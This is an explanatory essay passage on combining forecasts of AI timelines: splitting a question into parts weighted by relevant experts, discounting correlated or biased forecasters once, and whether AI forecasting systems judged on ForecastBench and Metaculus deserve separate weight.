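A question about AI timelines mixes several subjects, and nobody is an expert on all of them. One can split the question up and ask different people about each part, instead of giving each group one weight for the whole question.

One example is whether AI will be doing most of accountants' work by 2036. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps turned out in AI's favor, except where noted in the table.

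| Part of the question | Who is likely to know | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will spending on AI chips and data centres keep growing until 2032? | Investors, economists, superforecasters | 70% |
| Will AI pass realistic tests of an accountant's tasks by 2033? | AI builders, people who measure trends | 80% if spending keeps growing, 40% if not |
| Could an AI that passed do the job unsupervised? | Accountants, people who study minds | 60% |
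| Would firms have handed over most of the work by 2036? | Economists, regulators, superforecasters | 50% |

The chance that AI passes the tests is (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 68%

The chance that it can also do the job is 0.68 × 0.6 ≈ 41%

The chance that it is doing most of the work is 0.41 × 0.5 ≈ 20%

An AI builder who says 68% and an economist who says 20% may therefore agree about everything. The split also shows which disagreements are worth settling. If builders persuaded everyone that the 80% should be 95%, the final answer would rise only from 20% to 24%. If economists raised the estimated chance of adoption from 50% to 80%, the final answer would rise to 33%.

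People who study minds have a poor record of predicting what AI won't be able to do, but they know a lot about how a person can pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. Their opinions should therefore get more weight on what test results show than on what AI will be unable to do. Accountants' opinions should get weight on which parts of their job the tests leave out, because they know the work.

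Sarma and colleagues think that some inputs to AI forecasts contain real information. Trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware, and investment reflects the judgement of people with money at stake. They also recommend asking how a timeline would change under different investment levels or policies, because a 20% probability tells a government little unless it knows whether its actions would change that figure.

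Splitting a forecast into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each multiply to only 11%. The usual mistake is to forget that later steps get easier if the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, if AI can do an accountant's whole job unsupervised, it has probably also become better at persuading regulators and fitting into firms' software, so adoption is more likely than it looks today. It also helps to ask some people the whole question directly. If they say 45% and the parts multiply to 20%, someone has made a mistake, and it may be in the parts.

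### Discounting each fault once

Forecasters who share information deserve less weight together than their numbers suggest. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters all have a correlation of *c* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth only 2. ESPAI's 2,778 researchers therefore shouldn't outvote LEAP's 60 or so superforecasters by 46 to 1. It makes more sense to decide how much weight each group deserves and then divide that among its members.

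Self-selection and financial interest are harder to allow for, because they often push in the same direction. In the imaginary labs described earlier, half of the staff expect AGI within ten years, compared with a fifth of all computer scientists. Self-selection could easily explain that whole gap, since believers choose to work at the labs. If it does, a sceptic who lowers the labs' figure further because the companies need investors, and again because colleagues influence each other, would make lab staff look more sceptical than everyone else. It is safer to make one deduction for all the causes together, and to keep it smaller than the gap to allow for the possibility that lab staff know more.

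A measured record of past forecasts already includes the effects of bias. Suppose a company head predicts that AI will gain some ability in two years. Todd's rule of thumb changes that to between two and six years, which already corrects for any exaggeration meant to impress investors. Someone who then gives the forecast little weight because the company head has something to sell counts the same bias twice. A separate discount for self-interest makes sense only where there is no record, or where the incentive to exaggerate is stronger than it was when the record was made.

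One can make the same mistake with superforecasters, whose AI forecasts in the XPT were too low. One could respond by raising their AI forecasts or by giving them less weight, but doing both in full would penalise them twice for the same error. If one raises the forecasts first, the weights should depend on how accurate the raised forecasts would have been.

### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2026, AI forecasts have also been a serious candidate for weight. ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions about future events, so the answers can't have been in their training data. When Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench*, expert human forecasters were still more accurate than the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute later extrapolated the trend in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and projected that AI systems would match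 expert forecasters in November 2026.

AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, Cassi AI's, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median. The p-value for Cassi's overall result was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would be quite common if the two were equally good, which is consistent with equality but doesn't prove it.

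Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what the comparison means. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections can be checked:

- The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with few updates. The AI systems have answered different questions since, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty to compare them. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often, and both improve accuracy.
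- Many questions can be answered largely from databases. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.
- AI systems may be copying market prices. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its 2024 baseline grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The benchmark is also unfair in the other direction, against AI. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that it compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members.

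The complaint about copying also applies to people. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none reliably beat the market price it was given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

A more recent comparison supports near-parity between AI systems and professional forecasters. Each season Metaculus pits a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best AI systems on the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and far too little to rule out chance. The "large margin" that Good Judgment cited for the professionals in these contests has gone, though four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

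The Metaculus results also show that equal weights can fail when weaker forecasters are included. The team of the ten best AI systems almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 lost by 12 points per question. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to language models and found the same pattern. Equal averaging did well when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added, while Cooke's method identified the unreliable models from their answers to the test questions.

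Cooke's method may suit AI systems better than people, because an AI system can answer 1,546 questions in a day and few experts will answer that many. Using old questions to save time is risky because a model may have learned the answers in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's experiments, cites a study which found that telling models to pretend they didn't know what had happened didn't solve this problem. And by the time a system has built a good record on new questions, its developer may have replaced it with another whose record is unknown.

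AI systems have the same weakness on timelines as superforecasters, because their record comes mostly from questions that resolve within months. They also read the surveys, markets and essays that other forecasters write, so they may repeat opinions that have already been counted. If a market says 30% and superforecasters say 18%, the average is 24%. Adding an AI system that has copied the market raises the average to 26% without adding any information. Until someone shows that an AI system's errors on long-range questions differ from those of the people it reads, it should share the superforecasters' weight on timelines instead of getting its own.

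Who owns a forecasting system matters too. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A system built by xAI or Google DeepMind doesn't meet that standard for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, even if it predicts football and interest rates well.
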